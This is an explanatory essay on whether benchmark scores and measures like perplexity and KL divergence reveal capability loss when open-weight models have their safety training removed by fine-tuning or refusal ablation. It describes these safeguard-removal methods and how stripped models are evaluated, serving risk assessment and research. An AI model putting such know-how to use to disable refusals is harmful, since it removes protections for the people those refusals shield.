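# Do standard benchmarks show what language models lose when their safety training is removed?

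## What is a safety-stripped model, and what does the claim that it keeps its capabilities rest on?

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Before release, developers put most chat models through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests to write malware. A refusal usually reads something like "I can't help with that." A safety-stripped model is one that somebody has altered after release so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The original model is the released version before that alteration.

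Stripping mostly concerns open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines these as models whose parameters anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a model that causes problems. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change it, and nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly rates the safeguards of open-weight models as much easier to remove than those of closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

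There are two main ways to remove safety training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples. Refusal ablation, also called abliteration, suppresses the model's internal signal for refusal by editing its weights, without further training. Most of the direct evidence on what models lose comes from refusal ablation, and a result for one method may not hold for the other.

Papers and model cards (the documents released with a model) often state that a stripped model is as capable as its original. The evidence for this retention claim is usually a handful of test scores.

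### The tests

The most common of these scores is MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, using exam and practice questions from 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set has 14,079 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. An invented example in the same style is "Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver (B) pancreas (C) kidney (D) spleen." Under the original scoring method, the evaluator supplies the question followed by "Answer:", compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer, so the model doesn't generate any text.

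By 2024 the leading models were all scoring 86% to 87% on MMLU, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*, with 12,032 questions in 14 fields, most with ten options. The model writes out its reasoning before giving its answer, and a program called an answer parser then searches the output for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". If the parser finds no such phrase, it picks an option at random. An MMLU-Pro score therefore depends partly on whether the model states its answer in a form the parser recognises.

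GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. A problem might read, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" The model writes out its working, but it is scored only on whether its final number is 22. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse too readily, uses GSM8K with this exact-match scoring to measure multi-step arithmetic.

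IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, similar to "Describe a bicycle in under 60 words and use no commas." The program counts the words and checks for commas. The score doesn't measure how good the description is.

MT-Bench comes closest to ordinary use. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 two-turn conversations, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and role-play. In one, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks for it to be rewritten with every sentence starting with the letter A. A language model (GPT-4, in the original version) grades each of the 160 replies from 1 to 10, and the average is the score. To justify using a machine grader, Zheng and colleagues compared it with human experts. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time,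 slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that have a popular but false answer, such as "Do goldfish forget everything after three seconds?" A model that repeats the popular answer gets no credit.

Perplexity involves no questions at all. The evaluator takes an existing text of $N$ tokens and records the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

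$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better. Some papers instead report the logarithm of perplexity, called cross-entropy loss. As with the original MMLU, the model only assigns probabilities to text that someone else wrote.

### How the claim took shape

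*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, October 2023) provides an early and much simpler form of the evidence. Lermen and his colleagues used fine-tuning to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models. To check for damage, they compared the stripped models with the originals on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The 70-billion-parameter model's score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag. On that basis, they wrote that general performance did not appear to have suffered. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they did not assess the model's writing, conversation or worked solutions to problems.

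Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, extended the claim to refusal ablation and provided broader evidence for it. They studied 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and ran MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of science questions. For the largest model in each of five families, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points on MMLU, −0.4 to +0.7 on ARC, and −0.7 to +1.5 on GSM8K. Only TruthfulQA, which covers topics close to those that models refuse, fell consistently. They also compared the cross-entropy loss of the edited and unedited models on standard text and on text the models had generated.

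This was a better check than the one from 2023, if only because GSM8K problems take several correct steps in a row. But the tests ran without the chat template, the markers that frame a user's message in normal use, so they did not reproduce the way people talk to these models. That is defensible for a before-and-after comparison, and Arditi and colleagues explain that they were interested in relative change. In their list of limitations, they write that the coherence of a chat model is hard to measure and that they consider each of their metrics "flawed in various ways", but the abstract has only the phrase "minimal effect on other capabilities".

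Both papers and the models in them are now old, but their method is still used and has become a rule for deciding whether tampering succeeded. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well open-weight models withstand tampering, mostly by fine-tuning, counts tampering as successful if the model complies with more harmful requests and largely keeps its general capabilities. In its experiments, the only criterion for keeping those capabilities is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which may fall by at most 10% of its starting value.

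They have good reason to want some limit of this kind. When they searched for the fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful, with no other constraint, the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request but be unable to give much competent help.

### What the inference needs

Stripped of detail, the argument runs as follows.

1. The scores did not fall.
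2. The scores represent capability.
3. Therefore capability did not fall.

Papers sometimes give the claim that capabilities are kept, and the evidence for it, in a single sentence. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that refusal ablation changes MMLU scores by at most 2.1%, "leaving general capability intact".

Anyone with enough test questions can check whether a score fell, but the claim that a safety-stripped model keeps its capabilities depends mainly on the premise that scores represent capability. Most papers leave that premise unstated. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), an earlier version of TamperBench, states it, calling MMLU "a strong indicator" of general knowledge and reasoning. That is reasonable as a description of how MMLU ranks ordinary models, since better models tend to score higher.

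Across models trained in the usual ways, benchmark scores and capability rise together because more data and computation raise both. This correlation doesn't show that a single model keeps its capabilities when its safety training is removed. That conclusion requires that if the removal barely changes the model's score, it also barely changes its capability. This may not hold, because the removal may damage something that normally improves along with the score but plays no part in producing it.

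Zheng and colleagues published figures that show the gap. They compared LLaMA models, which had no chat training, with Vicuna models, which are LLaMA models fine-tuned on conversations.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, about 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-7B, full conversation set | 47.1 | 6.00 |

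Training LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations more than doubled its MT-Bench score but added only two points on MMLU. LLaMA-13B and the Vicuna model trained on the full conversation set have almost the same MMLU score, although LLaMA-13B converses poorly and the Vicuna model was decent by 2023 standards. An alteration that removed only what the selected conversations had added would lower the MMLU score by about two points and the MT-Bench score by more than half. None of these models is a stripped model, and there is no reason to expect stripping to do that much damage. The figures do show that a model's conversational ability can change greatly while its MMLU score barely changes, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that "no single benchmark can determine model quality".

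Some researchers who alter models for other purposes test them more cautiously. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which is about models that researchers deliberately modify to study, treats knowledge and chat quality as separate requirements, measuring knowledge with MMLU and chat quality with MT-Bench.

Hossain and colleagues do offer evidence for relying on a single score. When tampering lowered MMLU-Pro by 10% or more, it also lowered IFEval, MT-Bench, a mathematics test and a coding test by 10% or more in 79% to 89% of cases. But this result covers only models whose MMLU-Pro score fell by that much, while a retention claim is about models whose score held up. Suppose that 20 of 100 altered models show a clear fall on MMLU-Pro, and that 17 of those 20 also get worse at conversation. We still don't know how many of the other 80 got worse at conversation.

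The premise can also fail when a score changes but ability does not. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 MMLU questions to check whether an intervention had harmed its models. An instruction in the prompt to ignore the user's demographics raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.634 to 0.734, with no change to any weight. That increase is far larger than any MMLU change among the five models listed above from Arditi and colleagues. The researchers sensibly did not treat it as a change in capability. The same caution might apply to a ten-point fall after stripping.

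### Three things a model can lose

"Capability" covers several things, and a score combines them. Suppose the original model solves the baker's problem above and the stripped version gets it wrong.

The stripped model may have lost knowledge or skill. In that case, it can no longer multiply 6 by 12 or work out that the problem requires it, and rewording or repeating the question doesn't produce the right answer.

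A safety-stripped model may instead keep a skill but use it less reliably, solving a problem seven times in ten where the original solved it nearly always. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this distinction in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could complete the rule for the order of arithmetic operations when given its opening, but answered 3 when given "(1 + 1) × 2 =". Such a loss can be small on any one question but large over a long task. If a task requires 100 independent steps to all succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes it 37% of the time, and one that gets 98% right finishes it 13% of the time. By contrast, as Hendrycks and colleagues score MMLU, a model answers each question by choosing one letter.

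The change may instead be in the model's disposition, meaning what it tends to say out of everything it could say. Perhaps it now answers "about twenty" because it has drifted into a chattier style. Stripping is meant to change disposition, so this possibility is hard to rule out. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, in its released form with safety training in place, scored 0.0 on a biology test with free-form answers because it refused to comply. That score doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. Similarly, when a stripped model outscores its original on questions that the original refuses, the gain may reflect only its willingness to answer.

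The grader marks the baker's problem wrong in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to rerun the problem several times, reword the prompt, or read the output.

### Who relies on the claim

Whether a stripped model keeps its capabilities matters most to people who assess the risk of releasing weights. Tse and colleagues ask developers to estimate the "safety gap" before release, which is how much more dangerous capability a model has once somebody has stripped it. Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results of adversarial fine-tuning done before release. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals by fine-tuning and reported that the model could keep its capabilities on benchmarks such as GPQA (difficult science questions). They also trained further versions to be as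 capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

An undetected loss can make an assessor underestimate or overestimate the danger, depending on how they use the stripped model. If they run dangerous-capability tests on it, hidden damage lowers the results and makes the worst-case estimate too low, because somebody who strips the model with less damage will get more out of it. If they skip those tests and assume the stripped model can do everything the original can, they will overestimate the danger, and a useful model may stay unreleased unnecessarily. An assessor who mistakes a new answer format for lost ability may also decide that stripping ruins the model and that its safeguards are therefore safer than they look.

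People who test defences rely on the retention claim to decide which attacks count. A developer may train a model to resist stripping, and a tester then tries to strip it anyway. Under a rule like the one in TamperBench, the attack succeeds only if the model remains capable afterwards. If the chosen score misses a real loss of capability, the tester records a success for an attack that damaged the model, and so underrates the defence. The tester may also overrate a defence if the score falls for some superficial reason, because they then reject an attack that worked.

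Most people who use stripped models did not do the stripping. As Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can strip a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. These users have only the model card's claim that the model kept its capabilities. If the claim is wrong, they get a worse model than they expected and may well blame the original developer. Researchers sometimes use a stripped model as a stand-in for its original, for instance to see how it would answer questions that the original refuses. If the stripping caused damage they don't know about, they will attribute its effects to the original model. A measured loss that isn't real can also mislead them, by suggesting that refusal and skill are entangled inside the network when only the format of the model's answers has changed.

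## What does an unchanged MMLU score show?

People who claim that a model has retained its abilities cite MMLU more often than any other test. An unchanged score makes it very unlikely that the model has lost most of its knowledge of medicine and law. How much more the score shows depends on how the evaluator obtained it. In one of the two usual methods, the model never writes an answer.

### Scoring by letter and scoring by text

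Letter-probability scoring is MMLU's original method, and *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) still calls it the standard protocol. The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and ignores all other tokens.

Suppose that on the insulin question, where B (pancreas) is right, the model assigns a probability of 3% to B, 1% to each of the other three letters, and the remaining 94% to openings such as "The" or "Sure". The model gets the mark because B beats the other letters. In a chat, it would almost certainly begin with something other than a letter, and the score doesn't show how it would continue. It might explain the pancreas correctly, drift to another subject, or repeat one phrase until it reached its length limit. The mark would be the same in each case, because the test ends before the model produces a word.

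Scoring this way has advantages in a before-and-after comparison. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) points out that there is no parser to miss a correct answer and no randomness, so the score is the same every time.

The other method, which MMLU-Pro uses, is to let the model write a response and have a parser search it for the answer letter. The model gets the mark only if it produces the correct answer, states it in a form the parser recognises, and does so before reaching the length limit.

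*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024, a different team from MMLU-Pro's) compared the two methods on six chat models. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the most probable letter differed from the written answer on 51.4% of MMLU questions. For Mixtral, a larger and better model, the figure was 9.0%. When it had to write its answers, the small Llama model also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, though it still had a most probable letter for each. Stripping alone could therefore raise its written score.

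Those models date from 2023. With newer models, the two methods usually agree if the evaluator sets them up properly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Two versions with written answers gave 77.2% and 75.2%, and letter probabilities after a plain prompt gave 75.8%. Letter probabilities after a prompt in the chat template gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing, because the scorer looked for the letter where the model did not reliably put it. On cybersecurity tests, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found a gap between the two methods for eight of ten models. The median gap was 2.8 points and the largest was 40.9.

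For ordinary models, letter probabilities are often a fair substitute for written answers, since a model that can recognise the right option can usually write it down. But if removing safety training damaged a model's writing without affecting its ability to recognise the right option, its letter-probability score would not change.

### A control that allowed four tokens

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, from June 2026, is about whether models recognise harmful replies that somebody else began for them. The researchers used refusal ablation to find out whether that recognition depends on the model's refusal mechanism, and they ran MMLU to check that the edit had not broken the models. Six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions before and after the edit. They could write at most four tokens per question, and the first A, B, C or D counted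 as the answer. Five models' scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.7 points. The sixth model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%.

This test is a sensible check for gross damage, since an incoherent model would have scored around 25%, but it is very close to letter-probability scoring. "The correct answer is" takes about four tokens, so a model that starts with those words reaches the token limit before it gives a letter. A model has to produce a letter at once to score, and what it would have written next doesn't affect the result. The test involves no working, explanation or second turn, and the only instruction is to choose an option.

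In two cases from the same study, behaviour changed a great deal but the MMLU score barely changed. For comparison, the researchers made edits of the same kind that were unrelated to refusal. After these edits, Qwen3-14B claimed to have meant replies that had been started for it 87.6% of the time, up from 42.1%, while its MMLU score went from 64.8% to 64.2%. In Gemma-3-12B, the researchers concluded that refusal ablation had removed a substantial amount of harmless behaviour along with refusal, but the MMLU score went from 71.2% to 71.3%.

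The Qwen3-14B figure also looks too low. The unedited model scored 64.8% in this control but 75.6% elsewhere in the paper, on 500 questions with the same stated scoring rule. Chance in the choice of questions would explain a gap of perhaps five points. Verma's figures for the model are close to the higher score, so something in the measurement probably lowered the control score by about ten points, five times the largest change that followed refusal ablation.

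### When mathematics falls and knowledge does not

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters after refusal ablation. Young compared three edited versions of each model with the original, nine comparisons in all, on MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag.

| Test | Range of change across nine comparisons (points) | Worst case, before and after |
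|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.56 to −0.01 | 68.02% → 66.46% |
| HellaSwag | −1.54 to +0.15 | 78.62% → 77.08% |
| GSM8K | −18.81 to +1.51 | 70.89% → 52.08% |

The same edited version of Yi-1.5-9B is the worst case in all three rows. Its MMLU and HellaSwag scores stayed within 1.6 points of the original model's, but it solved about a quarter fewer of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. A model card that reported only MMLU and HellaSwag would omit that loss. A rule like TamperBench's, which tolerates a fall of up to a tenth, would count this model as intact if applied to MMLU but reject it if applied to GSM8K.

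The 1.56-point fall in the MMLU score is probably real, since Young puts the 95% margin of error at about 0.8 points for each score. But few readers would take such a small fall as a warning of the much larger loss in mathematics. The GSM8K score fell by 18.81 points, which chance can't explain because the margin of error there is about 2.7 points.

Such a large drop was not typical. In seven of the nine comparisons GSM8K moved by 1.51 points or less, and another edited version of the same Yi model gained 1.51. Young also scored GSM8K by strict match, so a correct number in an unexpected format counted as wrong, and the totals don't show how much of the drop came from that. If the loss is mostly genuine, Young's figures fit at least two explanations. Young suggests that mathematics and refusal may depend on some of the same parts of the network. The other possibility is that the edit made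 the model slightly less reliable at everything, and that this shows up most in a test where one mistake in several lines of working makes the answer wrong.

### Twelve stripped versions of one model

*Gemma 4 12B Unified*, an August 2026 comparison by Abliterlitics, an open-source project that examines altered models, covers more tests and more versions. It compares Google's original with twelve stripped versions that other people had published. Ten were made by editing weights and two by fine-tuning, which were published as adapters, small sets of extra weights that load on top of the original. The project ran the same 13 tests on all thirteen models with the same software and numerical precision, so the results avoid the differences in set-up that complicate comparisons across papers. When the project repeated the multiple-choice tests on the fine-tuned versions, the scores were within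 0.51 points of the first results.

Gemma 4 12B is a reasoning model, so it normally works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. The multiple-choice tests skipped this step because the evaluator compared the probabilities of the options directly. The original model scored 50.0% on MMLU-Pro this way, roughly 25 points below the figure Google publishes for it with reasoning switched on. Abliterlitics describes that gap as expected and treats only the differences between versions as meaningful. That is fair, but the scores still come from a mode that hardly anyone uses.

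The table shows the change from the original, in percentage points, for the five versions that lost the most on MMLU-Pro, and the range of changes for the other seven. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Version | MMLU-Pro | BBH | GPQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 50.0% | 72.9% | 38.9% | 58.6% |
| Largest fall | −22.4 | −22.2 | −6.1 | −0.5 |
| Second | −10.8 | −2.2 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
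| Third | −6.2 | −1.9 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Fourth | −5.6 | −3.9 | −8.1 | +1.2 |
| Fifth | −4.9 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| Other seven | −2.0 to 0.0 | −1.9 to +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.5 | −0.8 to +1.5 |

HellaSwag scores alone don't show which version was badly damaged. The one that lost nearly half its MMLU-Pro score sits in the middle of the HellaSwag range, and the version in fourth place gained 1.2 points. The problem extends beyond HellaSwag. Abliterlitics also averaged scores on four everyday tests, including HellaSwag, and on four academic tests. The worst version lost 2.6 points on the everyday average and 12.0 on the academic one.

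MMLU-Pro is much more informative, which is a fair argument for using a single score. Four of the five versions that lost 4.9 points or more on it also scored lower on GSM8K and IFEval. This fits the overlap that Hossain and colleagues found. When the score drops, the damage is usually broad. The reverse mostly held in this group too. The seven versions that stayed within 2.0 points on MMLU-Pro stayed within 1.4 points on both GSM8K and IFEval.

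Some losses still didn't show up clearly in MMLU-Pro scores. The version that lost 4.9 points had lost just under a tenth of its starting score, so it would narrowly pass TamperBench's limit, yet it fell 10.5 points on GSM8K, mainly because more of its answers never finished. Another version lost only 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro but 16.9 on a test of recognising sarcasm, one of the tasks within BBH. All twelve versions came from one model, and Young's Yi result, which used the older MMLU, suggests that the pattern of losses may differ in another model.

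Both fine-tuned versions are among the seven that held up, with MMLU-Pro changes of −0.1 and −1.8. These results are encouraging for removal by fine-tuning, but two versions are weak evidence, especially since one was fine-tuned to remove only some of the model's refusals.

### Why an easy test can hide damage

The original model scored 58.6% on HellaSwag, and guessing would give about 25%, so the score had room to fall. It probably stayed level because a model can answer many of the questions by preferring fluent English, and can lose a good deal of its reasoning ability before it loses that preference. Evaluators usually attach each of the four endings to the passage and count the one whose words the model assigns the highest average probability as its answer. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the passages or replaced them with "Lorem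 ipsum" filler, and about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. They also found that 85% of the questions included wrong endings with utterly implausible wording, such as a list of car-seat materials that names vinyl four times.

A more general reason is that multiple-choice scoring records only which option the model gives the highest probability, so it can miss damage on any question the model finds easy. Suppose the original model gives the right option a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, and the alteration moves 0.06 from the right option to the runner-up. The right option still leads, 0.84 to 0.11, so the score doesn't change. On a harder question, where the original probabilities were 0.40 and 0.35, the same shift gives 0.34 and 0.41, and the model's answer becomes wrong.

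*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in compressed models, whose weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory. One form of compression changed whether the answer was right on 8% to 16% of MMLU questions, but on only 3% to 6% of questions in PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. MMLU is becoming easy for the leading models, and the higher a model's starting score, the more of its answers are likely to lead the other options by a wide margin.

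### Answers that change in both directions

Accuracy on a hard test can also stay the same because gains and losses cancel. In the invented example below, a model and a version without its safety training answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | Stripped version right | Stripped version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| **Original wrong** | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

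Both models score 70%, but 160 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The stripped version now fails 80 questions that the original could answer. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. Across six forms of compression and seven tests, they found that accuracy moved by no more than 2% while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculated that if two models both score 60%, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 20% to 60%.

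Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right come close to balancing, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to how far the model's top option leads the second. In the largest Llama 2 chat model, that lead averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. One form of compression changed 13.2% of that model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. When a wrong answer changes, it also lands on the right option slightly more often than chance would predict.

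Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compared 8-bit and 6-bit copies of a very small Qwen3 model. The copies scored 49.5% and 49.8% respectively, but they chose different options on 15.8% of questions, counting moves from one wrong option to another. Their results also show that a changed answer isn't always a lost ability. Going from the original 16-bit weights to the 8-bit copy, which most users would call harmless, changed 5.0% of the answers and moved accuracy by 0.1 points. Many changed answers must be near ties in which the model was more or less guessing, and swapping one guess for another makes little difference to the user. Dutta and colleagues argue that changed answers still matter, because the compressed models with many of them also did worse on MT-Bench, where they had to write whole replies.

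All of this evidence comes from compression and similar alterations, not from removing safety training. But the mechanism doesn't seem specific to compression. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 altered copies of 19 models, covering nine kinds of alteration, including random noise. For every kind, the share of tokens on which the model's first choice changed stayed close to the average amount of probability that had moved between tokens. It would be surprising if refusal ablation were an exception.

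In the six-model control, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 69.4% to 70.1% after refusal ablation, a net gain of seven right answers per 1,000 questions. The model could have gained seven right answers and lost none, or gained 107 and lost 100. Anyone who still has both sets of answers could count the gains and losses without running either model again.

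## Can perplexity or KL divergence certify that a model is otherwise unchanged?

A benchmark compares two models by marking their answers. Perplexity and KL divergence instead compare the probabilities behind the answers, which requires no marking and can reveal shifts too small to change any answer. Dutta and colleagues recommend KL divergence, along with counts of changed answers, for checking compressed models, because compression should leave a model's visible behaviour alone. Removing safety training is meant to change behaviour, so people who do it can hope at most for a small divergence on harmless prompts. In refusal ablation, KL divergence is usually measured only on the first token of each reply. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared this measurement with the edited models' remaining abilities and found that one model that passed the KL check had lost more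 than half of its score on a programming test.

### The measures on a three-token reply

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the original model replies "It is Canberra", which we treat as three tokens. Each model assigns a probability to each token, given the question and the tokens before it.

| Token | Original model | Stripped model |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 |
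| Canberra | 0.75 | 0.30 |

By the formula in the first section, the original model's perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\ln 0.80 + \ln 0.90 + \ln 0.75}{3}\right) \approx 1.23,$$

and the same calculation gives 1.68 for the stripped model.

First-token KL divergence ignores the second and third tokens. It compares everything the two models might have written first. If $P_j(v)$ and $Q_j(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and stripped models give to token $v$ as the first token of their reply to prompt $j$, then over $M$ prompts

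$$D_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{v} P_j(v)\,\ln\frac{P_j(v)}{Q_j(v)}.$$

Say that only three first tokens are possible here, "It", "Canberra" and "The", and that their probabilities go from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06. Then

$$D_{\text{first}} = 0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.78} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.16} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.06} \approx 0.0015.$$

The result is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

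For teacher-forced divergence, the original model writes its answers first. The evaluator then feeds those answers to the stripped model one token at a time and records the probability it gives to each. With $p_i$ for the original's probabilities and $q_i$ for the stripped model's,

$$D_{\text{tf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ln p_i - \ln q_i\right).$$

In the example, this is (0.025 + 0 + 0.916) / 3, or about 0.31. It is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities. Teacher-forced divergence therefore compares the two models' perplexities on the original model's own answers.

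If most of the probability that "Canberra" lost has gone to "Sydney", the stripped model now gets the question wrong. The teacher-forced figure of 0.31 is higher than any Young found in the study's 42 main models. The first-token figure is only 0.0015, and it would be the same if the third token had not changed.

None of these measures uses replies that the stripped model writes itself. Even under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the original model's preceding tokens, so the evaluator never sees what the stripped model would have written on its own.

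### What a small average can hide

A model can change its answer at a very small KL divergence. Suppose the original gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45, and the stripped model has them the other way round. The divergence is

$$0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} + 0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.020.$$

Young accepted edited models with a first-token KL divergence of up to 0.1, five times as much. A shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 would add only 0.0008 to the divergence.

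Those are near ties, but averaging can also hide large changes. Suppose the original model is nearly certain of its first token on each of 100 prompts. The stripped model matches it exactly on 98 of them, but on the other two its probability for that token drops to 0.01. Those two prompts each have a KL divergence of about ln 100, or 4.6, so the average over all 100 is 0.092, which is still within Young's limit.

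Felicio calculated how often a model's first choice of token changes for a given KL divergence, where the divergence is averaged over every token of a text. For small and moderate divergences, the share of tokens with a new first choice grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so cutting the divergence to a hundredth cuts that share only to about a tenth. The share at a given divergence also varies about fourfold with the model and the text. At a KL divergence of 0.01, a model might have changed its first choice on 1.3% or 5.7% of tokens, which is about 4 or 17 tokens in a 300-token reply.

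Much of that variation comes from the averaging. In answers to mathematics problems, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, while in ordinary prose it is spread more evenly, so KL figures from different texts are hard to compare. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different original models and texts, keeping only pairs whose rates of changed choices differed by at least 10%. In 11% of those pairs, the model with the lower KL divergence had the higher rate of changed choices.

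Perplexity is also an average, and on long texts it can hide even more. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied how models copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model of the usual design can copy arbitrarily long stretches of one string confidently and correctly, it must copy some other long strings wrongly at almost the same perplexity. Their experiments compared a string of all zeros with one that was all zeros except for a final 1. As the strings got longer, the model became worse at telling them apart and kept writing zeros.

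As an invented example, suppose a model is asked to copy 999 zeros followed by a 1, and it gives each zero a probability of 0.999 and the final 1 a probability of 0.001. It gets the last digit wrong, but its perplexity is 1.008, compared with 1.001 on a string of 1,000 zeros that it copies perfectly. Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend in Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model, though with more noise.

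Perplexity also depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a less accurate model can score better. Suppose two models answer questions that each have two possible answers. One is right 90% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99, so its perplexity is 1.60. The other is right only 85% of the time but gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.85, so its perplexity is 1.53, a lower and therefore better score. If removing safety training made a model slightly less confident and slightly less accurate, its perplexity might not change, or might even improve.

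### Measuring the wrong text

The evaluator also has to choose which text to measure, and the damage may appear only in other text. In one of several examples from research on long inputs, *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) adapted Llama-2-7B to read longer inputs than it was trained on, then gave it an arithmetic task. At 8,192 tokens, the adaptation cut perplexity from over 100 to 4.39, yet the model still rarely produced the exact answer. At 16,384 tokens, perplexity on the answer digits alone was about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing digits at random would give. Most of the text was easy to predict, and the few answer digits had little effect on the average.

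*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) similarly reports that, across models with different designs, training loss (the logarithm of perplexity) did not track how well the models handled long inputs. The evidence is mixed, though. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity on short texts predicts performance on short tasks well, but several teams found that this relationship does not hold for long ones. But when researchers adapted a single base model in different ways, perplexity on long reports did track the results on long tasks. That is closer to stripping, where both models also share an origin. The survey also describes an improved version of perplexity that restores the correlation. Veličković and colleagues discuss a version that averages over far fewer tokens, so a single error affects the result more.

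For a stripped model, the gap is more likely to be between casual requests and demanding work. Young measured first-token KL divergence on 100 harmless prompts and teacher-forced divergence on 350 others, from sets designed to catch models that refuse too readily. These prompts are reasonable for detecting unwanted changes in ordinary behaviour, but they don't test programming, where the largest losses appeared.

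### Fifty-six edited models

All of Young's stripped models came from refusal ablation. The study tested ten original models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, before and after editing, on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, IFEval and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, which run the code the model writes. The main results cover 42 edited models. Each model's average change across the five tests was between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Young treats differences of one or two points on a single test as noise, so most of the edited models had lost little that these tests can detect.

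After adding repeat runs and a few controls, Young had 56 edited models in which to compare capability with KL divergence. He used Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to +1 (identical). If KL divergence tracked damage, its correlation with the change in capability would be clearly negative.

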